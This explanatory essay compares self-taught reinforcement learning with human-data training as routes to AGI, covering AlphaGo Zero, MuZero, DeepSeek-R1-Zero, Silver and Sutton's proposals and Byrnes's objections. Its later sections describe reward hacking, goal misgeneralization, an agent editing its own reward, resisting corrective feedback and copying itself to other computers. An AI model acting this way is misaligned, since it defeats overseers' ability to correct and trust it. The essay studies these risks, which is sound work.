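# Self-taught AI as a route to AGI: how effective and how dangerous it would be

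## What self-taught AI is and what the question asks

Self-taught AI, also called learning from scratch, learns from its own trial and error rather than from human examples. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go in 2017 without studying any human games. Most of the AI that people use today comes from human-grounded development, in which engineers build a system from human text, examples and judgements and often add trial and error.

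The choice between the two matters most to those who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to learn and do most of the intellectual work that people can do. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, argues for the self-taught route. In a 2025 talk reported by Harris (2025) in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, he said that giving a machine the knowledge humans already have "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. He has since left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026). Other researchers think the self-taught route is the most dangerous one a developer could take. The dispute involves about a dozen technical terms, most of which can be explained with a simple game.

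### Learning a game by trial and error

Suppose a program has to learn Connect Four. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid of seven columns, and the first to line up four wins.

The program's policy is the learned rule it uses to choose moves. For any position, the policy gives each of the seven columns a probability. In modern systems, these probabilities usually come from a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so at first the program drops its discs more or less anywhere.

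Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. Somebody first has to write a reward function, the rule that turns what happens into the number that training tries to increase. For Connect Four it could be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. DeepMind used exactly this scheme for the original AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, give the rule by which the weights change after a game:

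Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

Here ρ stands for the weights, p(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to move *a* in position *s*, and z is the result of the game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The derivative gives the direction in which to nudge the weights to make the move more likely. The rule nudges them in that direction after a win and in the opposite direction after a loss. This is crude, because every move in a won game becomes more likely, including blunders. Good moves become more likely than bad ones only over a great many games, because they appear in wins more often.

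A value function is a learned estimate of how much future reward a situation or plan will bring. A value of +0.6 for a Connect Four position is an estimate that the program will win about 80% of the games that continue from there (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, ignoring draws). These estimates let a program look ahead in games too large to calculate to the end. A game of Go has about 250 legal moves a turn and lasts about 150 turns, which makes too many lines of play for any computer to follow. AlphaGo used its policy to limit the search to promising moves and its value function to judge positions without playing every line to the end.

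Looking ahead also requires knowing what each move leads to. For Connect Four, a programmer can write the rules into the code. Where nobody can write the rules down, a system can learn a world model, which predicts what follows from an action. Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, give an example in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, their essay on where the field should go. A health assistant's world model would predict how a user's heart rate or sleep would change if the assistant recommended a local gym.

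Finally, the program needs an opponent. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the program, so training requires no human players or records of their games, and the opponent improves as fast as the learner. AlphaGo played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself so that it would not learn to beat only its latest version.

### Learning from people first

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a neural network that first learns to predict human text. This stage is called pretraining, and developers measure the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then usually show the model examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, often with a reward from a second model trained to predict what people prefer. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this sequence as conventional.

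Silver and Sutton object to that kind of reward, which they call human prejudgement because a person judges an answer before anyone has seen its results. They prefer a grounded reward, which measures events in the environment. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward would depend on whether the people who ate the cake found it tasty, not on an expert's opinion of the recipe.

Training on human data leaves a model with a human prior, the tendencies it has before RL changes them. A Connect Four program would have one if it began by studying human games, as AlphaGo did. AlphaGo's first network learned from 30 million positions on an internet Go server and predicted the expert's move 57% of the time in positions it had not seen. RL then produced a network that beat this imitator in more than 80% of their games. Yet the imitator worked better as the part of AlphaGo that proposed moves for the search.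 Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose from a varied set of promising moves, whereas RL had concentrated on the single best one. So a model's human prior can be useful even if the model performs the task itself better after RL.

Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. This is fairly easy in Connect Four, because the reward counts wins, which are what the designers want. It is harder when a user wants to get fitter and the reward combines heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Those numbers are only proxies for fitness, and a system might raise them in ways the user would dislike.

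Steven Byrnes describes another difficulty in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*. A developer who wants an AGI to try to cure Alzheimer's disease cannot simply write code that refers to "curing Alzheimer's", because that concept is buried in a huge learned structure inside the system that is hard to interpret.

### Where people come in

Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, uses "learning from scratch" more broadly than the term is used in the debate over human data. For Byrnes, it covers anything that starts out useless and becomes useful by learning, including LLMs and even an empty flash drive. Byrnes also points out that a system that learns from scratch is not a blank slate, because it starts with a learning algorithm, an architecture and various settings. This is true in the narrower sense too, and in an AI, people provide those starting components.

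Human input can enter an AI system in five places: the training examples, the reward, the environment, the learning algorithm, and the choice of which systems to keep. A system can have a lot of human input in one place and almost none in another.

Training examples are the most visible of these, and their number varies enormously. DeepMind's mathematics program AlphaProof falls in the middle. Silver and Sutton report that it started with around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning.

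People also write the reward function, even when they supply no examples. For Go, they only had to copy the aim of the game. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an LLM from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the designers rewarded correct final answers and a fixed format but did not constrain the reasoning that led to the answer. In mathematics, the reward was 1 if the model's answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Guo and colleagues avoided using a neural network as the judge on such tasks because they had seen that it makes reward hacking more likely, meaning that the model earns high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

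The environment is easier to overlook. AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, was given the rules of Go but was not taught strategy. Harris is therefore wrong about the rules when he writes that it learned Go "without ever being taught the game's rules or strategy". In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list what AlphaGo Zero had from the start. It had the list of legal moves in every position and perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to simulate the result of any sequence of moves. It also had a precise scoring method, because the usual human methods are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their borders.

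MuZero dropped most of this help. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the built-in rules with a world model that the program learns for itself. The model only has to predict the reward, policy and value well enough to plan with, so its internal state need not resemble a real board. MuZero still receives the list of legal moves for the current position, but not for the positions it simulates while looking ahead.

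An environment can also include people. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this in a footnote: "Experience and human data are not exact opposites." A dog learns entirely from experience, but its experience includes human beings. An AI that learned by trial and error on the internet would similarly keep encountering human writing, though nobody would have selected that writing for it to imitate. Silver and Sutton also propose steering such systems by adjusting the reward function according to how satisfied users say they are.

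People always design the learning algorithm, and they often build in some knowledge of the task. AlphaGo Zero's network matched the 19-by-19 board, and its training used the fact that rotating or mirroring a Go position doesn't change its meaning. This is still human knowledge about Go, though very little compared with 30 million expert positions.

Developers also choose which systems to keep. AlphaGo Zero's designers automated this choice: each new version played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. With commercial models, the choice also depends on human standards of good behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), on the chat model GPT-6 Astra, describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from use even inside the company. A little like an animal breeder, a developer who keeps discarding the versions that behave badly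 will shape the ones that remain, even without giving any of them a human example.

GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, has human input in all five places. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text. OpenAI also trained the model on images, audio, video, users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT, and material that experienced professionals created to represent real office work.

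| System | Training examples | Reward | Environment | Learning algorithm | Which systems to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | 30 million positions from human games | Win or loss | Go, with the rules built in | Human design, including hand-made Go features | Researchers compared variants in a tournament |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | None | Win or loss | Go, with the rules built in | Human design, fitted to the board and its symmetries | Automatic contest between versions |
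| MuZero (2019) | None | Game result, or points in Atari video games | Games, with legal moves given only for the current position | Human design, adapted from AlphaZero | Latest version always generates the next games |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining, but no worked examples of reasoning afterwards | Correct answer and correct format | Exam, competition and programming questions | Human design, applied to a pretrained LLM | Researchers found its output hard to read and built a successor, DeepSeek-R1 |
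| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, plus other media and professionals' examples | OpenAI's grading, which it adjusts for alignment | Text, software and tasks that largely come from people | Human design, combining pretraining and RL | Alignment evaluation can block a model |

Despite their similar names, AlphaGo Zero and DeepSeek-R1-Zero differ greatly in how much they relied on human data. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was given no human examples of reasoning between pretraining and RL, but its base model had already learned from a vast collection of web pages and e-books, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say that this exposure lets the model produce plausible solutions, from which RL can pick out the good ones. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is therefore evidence of how much RL can add to what a model has learned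 from human data. Evidence of what a system would achieve without human data has to come from systems like AlphaGo Zero and MuZero.

### Two separate claims

The question about self-taught AI combines two claims: that learning from scratch is the most effective route to AGI, and that it is the most dangerous.

"Most effective" can mean that this route would reach AGI soonest, or that it would eventually produce the most capable systems. The second could be true without the first, because a self-taught system has to rediscover a great deal that a pretrained one learns from text, so it might start far behind and still become more capable. "Most dangerous" could refer to how likely a disaster is or to how bad it would be.

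Either claim can be true without the other. Learning from scratch could produce the most capable systems without being the most dangerous route, if people could keep correcting the reward function as the system learned. If self-taught systems were slower to build than LLMs but much harder to control, the route could be the most dangerous but not the most effective. In practice the claims affect each other, because a system with very limited abilities can do little harm. Even Silver and Sutton, who favour learning from experience, accept that it will increase certain safety risks. They write that systems that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

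Four positions follow, depending on which of the claims a person accepts:

- Learning from scratch is the most effective route, and its dangers are manageable, which is roughly Silver and Sutton's view.
- It is both the most effective route and the most dangerous, because it could produce very capable systems that have not picked up human values along the way.
- It is the most dangerous route without being the most effective, so developers should build on human text and human judgement.
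- It is neither, because human data offers a better way to AGI, but a system that has never learned from human writing might be safer, having had less chance to learn how to deceive or manipulate people.

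## The case that self-taught AI is the most capable route and can be made safe

### Why human data might not be enough

Silver and Sutton argued in 2025 that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, or soon will. More text of the same kind also wouldn't contain what nobody has discovered yet, such as a new theorem or drug.

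Silver and Sutton want a source of data that improves as the system does. A system that acts and observes the results has such a source because, as in self-play, it reaches situations as it grows stronger that a weaker system never would. They expect a strong learner to outgrow any fixed method of generating artificial training data. In a 2026 interview with WIRED, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compared systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel.

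Human judgement is the other bottleneck, because a system that learns from an expert's scores isn't rewarded for a strategy that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton call this an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) illustrates it with move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The experts commenting on the game were sure the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be a key to AlphaGo's win. If those experts had scored AlphaGo's moves during training, they would probably have taught it never to play that move.

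Grounded rewards remove this ceiling, because the system is rewarded for a good result even if every expert expected a bad one. Silver and Sutton think the world is full of suitable measurements, including profits, exam results, energy consumption and carbon dioxide levels. A system looking for stronger materials could use the tensile strength calculated by a simulator as its reward.

None of this rules out pretraining. AlphaGo had trained on millions of human positions before it played move 37, so the move is evidence for grounded rewards but not for learning from scratch. A developer can also give an LLM grounded rewards, for instance by running the code it writes and checking the result. Silver and Sutton treat such systems as early signs of the change they want.

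Silver and Sutton also argue that imitating human reasoning would limit a system to the ideas of its time. If a system had been trained on the reasoning and expert answers of 5,000 years ago, it might have explained a physical problem by spirits in objects. With data from 1,000 years ago it might have appealed to God, from 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics, and from 50 years ago to quantum mechanics. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their principles to fit the results. A system that only imitates can't do this, and they say it would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Today's ideas presumably contain errors too, and an imitator would inherit them.

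This is a good argument against relying on imitation alone, but a weaker one for discarding human data, because the people who made each of those advances had learned the older ideas first. The system Silver and Sutton describe also has "inherited assumptions", which it tests against reality.

The case for starting with nothing depends on exploration, the part of trial and error in which a system tries actions it doesn't yet know to be good. Silver and Sutton observe that LLM developers rely less on exploration because their models start with strong prior knowledge from humans. This saves a lot of time, but it may also keep a model close to what people already do. LLMs also reason in human language. Silver and Sutton think more efficient ways of thinking almost certainly exist, and that a system could discover them by learning how to think from experience. According to Kahn, purists such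 as Silver now believe that a superintelligence, an AI smarter than any human, will have to discard human knowledge and work from first principles.

### The bitter lesson and "reward is enough"

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) had already made a historical argument for relying less on human knowledge. It describes a pattern that recurs across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first and satisfies them. Then progress levels off, and eventually a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes their program.

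The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features with neural networks that learn their own.

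Sutton's explanation is that computing power keeps getting cheaper. With a fixed amount of it, a researcher can improve a program mainly by adding human knowledge, but over slightly more than the length of a typical project, much more computation becomes available. Search and learning can use this extra computation, whereas hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a program and make the computation harder to use. Sutton therefore wants researchers to build in only the methods for discovering things, not their own discoveries.

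LLM developers could argue that the same lesson supports their approach. Pretraining is a general method that uses enormous amounts of computation, and nobody writes the rules of grammar into the model by hand. The speech recognition systems that Sutton praises also learned from "huge training sets". So the essay argues against programming human knowledge into a system, and objecting to learning from human text requires a further argument.

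Sutton has since taken that step. In a July 2026 talk in Shanghai, he said that transferring knowledge from people to machines has reached its limit, according to a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (金, 2026, *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*). He also said that LLMs are limited because they have no goals, and that without a reward, a model cannot judge whether it has behaved well or badly. That is a fair description of pretraining, but it fits less well with models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which, after pretraining, received a reward for every correct answer.

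A system that starts without human knowledge needs something to make it acquire all the abilities that people get from their upbringing and culture. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that reward can do this. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving an agent's single goal of maximising reward in its environment.

"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel that acts to minimise its hunger. The squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them and remember where they are. It also needs some social intelligence to mislead other squirrels about the hiding places. Nobody has to reward these abilities separately, because a squirrel that lacked them would go hungry. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would benefit from understanding language, since conversations can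 help it predict future messes.

Silver and colleagues think that many different simple rewards would produce much the same abilities, provided that the environment is rich enough to require them. A squirrel that minimised pain instead of hunger, for example, would still need to see, move and handle objects. The hypothesis would be trivial if the designer could choose a special reward for each ability, such as a point for every grammatical sentence. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that trial and error is the most general way to acquire these abilities, and that a powerful enough learner in a rich environment would develop general intelligence.

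If they are right, a developer who wants a capable system has a lot of freedom in choosing the reward. But a system's intelligence then gives little assurance about its goals, since many different goals could have produced it. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) object in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that a single-number reward may not be enough to produce an aligned AGI.

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go

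The best experimental support for the self-taught route is AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues described in *Nature* in October 2017. It trained by repeating a loop of search, self-play and network updates.

A single neural network takes in a position and its recent history and outputs the policy's move probabilities, **p**, and a value, *v*, between −1 and +1 for the player whose turn it is. Both outputs are useless at first because the network's weights start out random.

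The program then searches ahead before each move, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds in total. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move *a* with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + C · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a. P(a) is the probability that the network assigned to the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves in the position, and C is a constant that sets how much the program explores. A move with a high P(a) that the search has rarely tried gets a large bonus. The bonus shrinks with each try, so Q(a) gradually outweighs P(a). When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along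 the path that led there.

When the search ends, it turns the visit counts into new move probabilities, **π**. These usually favour much stronger moves than **p** does, because the search has looked further ahead. The program plays both sides, choosing each move from **π**, until the game ends. It then records the result *z* as +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move.

The third step adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

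l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises bad predictions of the result. If the network gives a position a value of 0.2 and the player goes on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. With a value of 0.9, it is only 0.01.

The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. Suppose that in Connect Four the search puts 70% on the centre column and 30% on the one next to it, while the network gives them 40% and 30% and spreads the rest over the other columns. The term is then −(0.7 × log 0.4 + 0.3 × log 0.3), or about 1.00. If the network matched the search exactly, the term would be about 0.61, the lowest possible value for these search probabilities.

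The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by *c*, which Silver and colleagues set to 0.0001. It discourages large weights, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training games instead of learning patterns that also apply to new ones.

The improved network goes back into the search, which becomes stronger and gives the network a better target to learn from. In effect, the network learns to guess immediately what the program would otherwise have to work out by searching. Each position has its own target, based on a search of that position, which is much more precise than the original AlphaGo's rule of treating every move in a won game alike.

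### The results in Go, chess and shogi

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol and had taken several months to train. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, although it ran on four of Google's specialised chips and AlphaGo Lee ran on 48.

Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network over 40 days and 29 million games. They compared the programs on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

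| Program | Learned from human games? | Elo rating | Match against AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 | No match reported |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 | Lost 0–100 to the three-day version |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes, before self-play | 4,858 | Lost 11–89 to the 40-day version |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 | – |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 | – |

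The researchers also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. It predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves correctly, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network trained for three days and 51.3% for the one trained for 40 days. It also played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within the first 24 hours of training and ended up far ahead. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

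For supporters of the self-taught route, this is the central result, because they take it to show that a system can know more about what works while knowing less about what people would do. The comparison is limited, though, because the imitator learned from amateur games and never had a chance to improve by self-play. The experiment therefore compares pure imitation with pure trial and error, while most LLM developers now combine the two.

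AlphaGo Master is closer to that combination. It had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but began by learning from human games, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11, which suggests that starting from human games was at best unnecessary. But Master also used hand-designed features and a separate fast method for playing positions out to the end, and either could have weakened it. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is even harder to attribute to the absence of human data, because AlphaGo Lee had an older type of network. When Silver and colleagues tested the two changes in network design separately, each improved playing strength by roughly 600 Elo points.

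After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was greedily capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it had grasped the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. But it was slow to understand ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human players learn. A system that learns alone can therefore acquire human knowledge in a very different order than people do, and may for a while lack some simple knowledge even when it is highly capable.

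A few weeks later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) showed that the method also worked for chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero used almost the same settings for all three games and, unlike AlphaGo Zero, did not use the board's symmetries. It passed Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours of training, though on more than 5,000 specialised chips. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million, so its network must have been much better at picking out the moves worth considering. In self-play it also found the 12 most popular human openings.

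AlphaZero used the same algorithm for all three of its games, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each one, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The games also have exact rules and a clear winner. Silver and Sutton accept that systems of this kind never moved from simulations to open-ended problems in the real world, and that LLMs became dominant because human text covers a huge variety of tasks. In their view, the field gained breadth, but its systems could no longer discover their own knowledge. They believe the field can now have both, because AI systems have learned to use computers and other tools that connect them to the world.

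### Clune's more radical version

People still designed AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm and chose its game. In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, proposes automating those parts too. His AI-generating algorithm would be a fairly simple process that produces general AI by learning as much as possible of what is needed to build it.

Clune contrasts this with what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then have to combine dozens or hundreds of them into one machine. Like Sutton, he appeals to the history of AI, in which learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones. He also argues that his approach is the only one we know can work, because Darwinian evolution, an unintelligent process, began with simple replicators and eventually produced the human mind.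 But evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation", and nobody knows how much of it a developer could leave out.

The proposal has three pillars. The first is to search automatically for network architectures, which determine how a network's parts connect. By 2019 such searches had produced architectures that beat the best human-designed ones on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

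The second pillar is to learn the learning algorithm. An outer process trains a network on many tasks and rewards it for learning each new one quickly, much as evolution shaped brains that learn within a lifetime. Clune's group used this approach to try to reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which neural networks overwrite old skills as they learn new ones. They tested it on sequences of 600 tasks.

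The third pillar is to generate the environments, including the reward function that defines success in each. Clune considers this the hardest and least studied pillar. He thinks it's necessary because a program eventually stops learning anything new from self-play in a fixed world. A program that plays Go or virtual football against itself will never learn to drive, write poetry or do science, however long it plays. His group's first attempt, an algorithm called POET, creates new challenges while training systems to solve them.

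It's hard to say what the process that generates environments should aim for. Rewarding intelligence directly would probably fail because every early candidate would score zero, just as bacteria would if someone tried to breed clever ones using IQ tests. Clune also points out that people rarely arrive at great inventions by aiming straight at them. Microwave ovens came out of radar research, and rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have led to them.

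*Reward is enough* has this difficulty too. A simple reward produces broad abilities only in an environment that requires them and in which an untrained agent can make progress. Someone or something has to supply that environment. Silver and Sutton would use the real world and the internet, while Clune would have an algorithm create environments.

Clune thought his approach, AI-generating algorithms, was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, though he was highly uncertain. He expected manually designed systems to perform better in the near to middle term. He also expected an AI-generating algorithm to produce a machine whose inner workings people do not understand.

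### How Silver and Sutton would keep it safe

Winning was all that AlphaGo Zero's designers wanted, but a system acting in the world needs a reward that people can correct. Silver and Sutton propose to make the reward function itself a neural network, which takes in what happens between the system, its user and the environment and produces a single number. Learning then takes place on two levels:

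- At the lower level, the system learns to maximise a reward based on grounded signals, such as heart rate or exam results.
- At the upper level, feedback from users changes how the reward function selects and combines those signals.

Suppose a user asks for help learning Spanish and the reward is the user's exam score. The system might find that drilling old exam papers raises the score fastest, but the user might complain that they still can't hold a conversation. The upper level would then give exam scores less weight and perhaps add a measure of how well conversations go. The system would resume learning by trial and error with the improved reward. Silver and Sutton like this design because a small amount of human feedback can guide a large amount of independent learning.

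They apply the same idea to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because that is its only goal. They write that if the reward is adjustable, signs of human concern could lead to a change in the goal before the AI uses up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set targets for one another and revise them when somebody games the system, but acknowledge that, as with people, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

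This works only if people notice the problem in time to act and the system doesn't interfere with the feedback or resist the change. These conditions are not hard to meet with a language tutor, but they are harder to meet with a highly capable system that has long-term goals. Byrnes doesn't think the proposal solves the problem.

Silver and Sutton see a second safety benefit in the system's ability to adapt. A fixed AI can become unsuited to a world that has changed, for example after a pandemic or the failure of important hardware. A system that keeps learning could adjust, and it could also change course when it notices that its behaviour is causing concern or distress. This would be valuable, but a system can notice distress without wanting to relieve it. The motive would still have to come from the reward function, so this benefit depends on the two-level scheme working.

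A third benefit is that the physical world is slow. Even if an AI designs a drug, testing it in patients takes a long time, and Silver and Sutton think such delays may act as a natural brake on how fast an AI could improve itself. The delays would also slow LLMs, which would need the same trials, and they would slow the self-taught route's progress to AGI. Harris reports that the physicist Kyle Cranmer said in a 2025 panel discussion that reinforcement learning does well where experiments are fast and nearly free, as in Go, but that real experiments take time and money. The more a developer replaces real experiments with simulation, the less these delays would slow the AI.

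Failure is also too dangerous in some experiments. Another panellist, Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, said such a system could control the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider, except that a single error would melt the beam pipe. Silver agreed that the method belongs in "areas where mistakes are small and it can learn from those small mistakes", and advised against letting an AI loose on nuclear arsenals. That rule is sensible for a narrow system but harder to apply to an AGI, which would be useful because it could work in almost any area.

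Silver and Sutton accept that some safety risks will rise and don't claim that these benefits cancel them out. They write that systems acting on their own over long periods will demand "a high bar of trust and responsibility", and call for more safety research. Their essay includes no experiments on the two-level reward, which they present as a sketch of one possible approach among several.

### Who is trying it in 2026

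Silver's London-based company, Ineffable Intelligence, is the largest attempt so far. Kahn reported in January that Silver wants it to build "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In the WIRED interview, Silver called the mission "making first contact with superintelligence". He uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that could discover new forms of science, technology, government or economics for itself.

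Investors have backed this approach heavily. Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest ever seed investment (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

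Four of the six cofounders the company named in September are Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. Three of them, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, worked with him on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. Oh will run reinforcement learning at the new company.

Ineffable's plan is stricter than the one in Silver and Sutton's essay, which allows some human data. Writing for Sequoia, an investor in the company, Huang and Lin say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will learn everything from its own experience, without pretraining, from basic motor skills to major intellectual breakthroughs. The company does not appear to have published research results yet, so there is no public evidence of its progress or of how it intends to control such a system.

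Sutton has cofounded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. They want to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience, as they explained in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. An LLM's weights, by contrast, usually stay fixed once developers release it. Sutton finds it odd that the field has a special term, continual learning, for something that people and animals do all the time.

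They argue from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent knows is an approximation that it has to keep updating. For the same reason, they regard artificially generated training data as "a big mistake". On this point Oak Lab differs from Clune, who would train AI in worlds invented by an algorithm.

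Oak Lab's main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a system that learns throughout its life can lose its old skills. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The company aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters, or adjustable weights, that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses.

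## The case that self-taught AI is the most dangerous route

Like Silver and Sutton, Steven Byrnes expects the most powerful future AI systems to be RL agents that have more in common with MuZero than with LLMs, and he has worked full time for years on aligning such agents. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), a reply to their essay, he argues that nobody knows how to write a reward function that would make such an agent care about people. He expects an agent without one to behave like a sociopath, cooperating as long as that benefits it and turning on people when it no longer does.

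Some of this argument rests on the behaviour of real systems. The most alarming parts are predictions about systems that nobody has built.

### How the agent chooses a plan

Byrnes has in mind an actor-critic agent with a world model. The actor is the part that proposes actions, and the critic is a value function. Suppose such an agent works as a fitness coach. It decides what to do in roughly this way:

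1. The actor comes up with a plan, such as suggesting a walk before breakfast.
2. The world model predicts what would follow. The user will probably go, and will sleep better that night.
3. The critic scores the predicted outcome.
4. The agent compares the scores of several plans and carries out the best one.
5. The reward function measures what really happened, and the critic adjusts its estimates to fit.

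The adjustment in the last step often follows a rule called temporal difference learning:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the critic's estimate before the action, r is the reward, and V(s′) is the estimate afterwards. The number γ makes later rewards count a little less, and α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose V(s) is 5 points, the agent receives 2 points, and V(s′) is 4 points. If γ is 1, the old estimate was 1 point too low, so the critic raises it.

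The reward function evaluates an action only after the agent has taken it. When choosing a plan, the agent relies on the critic, which has learned to approximate the reward only in situations like those the agent has already met. An inventive plan leads to new situations, where the critic's score may be far from the eventual reward.

The system can therefore diverge from its designers' intentions in two ways. Reward hacking happens when the reward function doesn't match what the designers want. If the critic doesn't match the reward function, the system can show goal misgeneralization, in which it learns a goal that fits the reward in training but not in new situations.

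Researchers have seen a lot of reward hacking. In the video game Coast Runners, an AI steering a boat scored points by spinning in circles instead of following the course. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) mentions a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. AlphaGo Zero had no opportunity to hack its reward, because the reward was the result of the game. A commenter on Byrnes's reply argued more generally that pure RL's great successes came in games and similar settings, where designers could make the reward almost impossible to cheat. We can therefore learn little from those successes about how a self-taught system would treat a reward for something like fitness.

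Byrnes thinks the clearest examples of goal misgeneralization come from people, though there are examples in AI too. In his view, the human brain runs a kind of RL, with a built-in reward function that makes pain bad and food good when a person is hungry. An addictive drug would produce a high reward, yet many people refuse to try it because they don't want to become addicted. Some people even change their own reward function, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. This is sensible from the person's point of view, but a designer who hopes to steer an agent through its reward function could no longer rely on it if the agent started editing it.

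In the comments, Byrnes adds that goal misgeneralization usually corrects itself in an agent that keeps learning. The agent tries the plan, gets less reward than expected, and the critic updates. The exceptions are situations the agent deliberately avoids and irreversible actions, such as copying itself to other computers.

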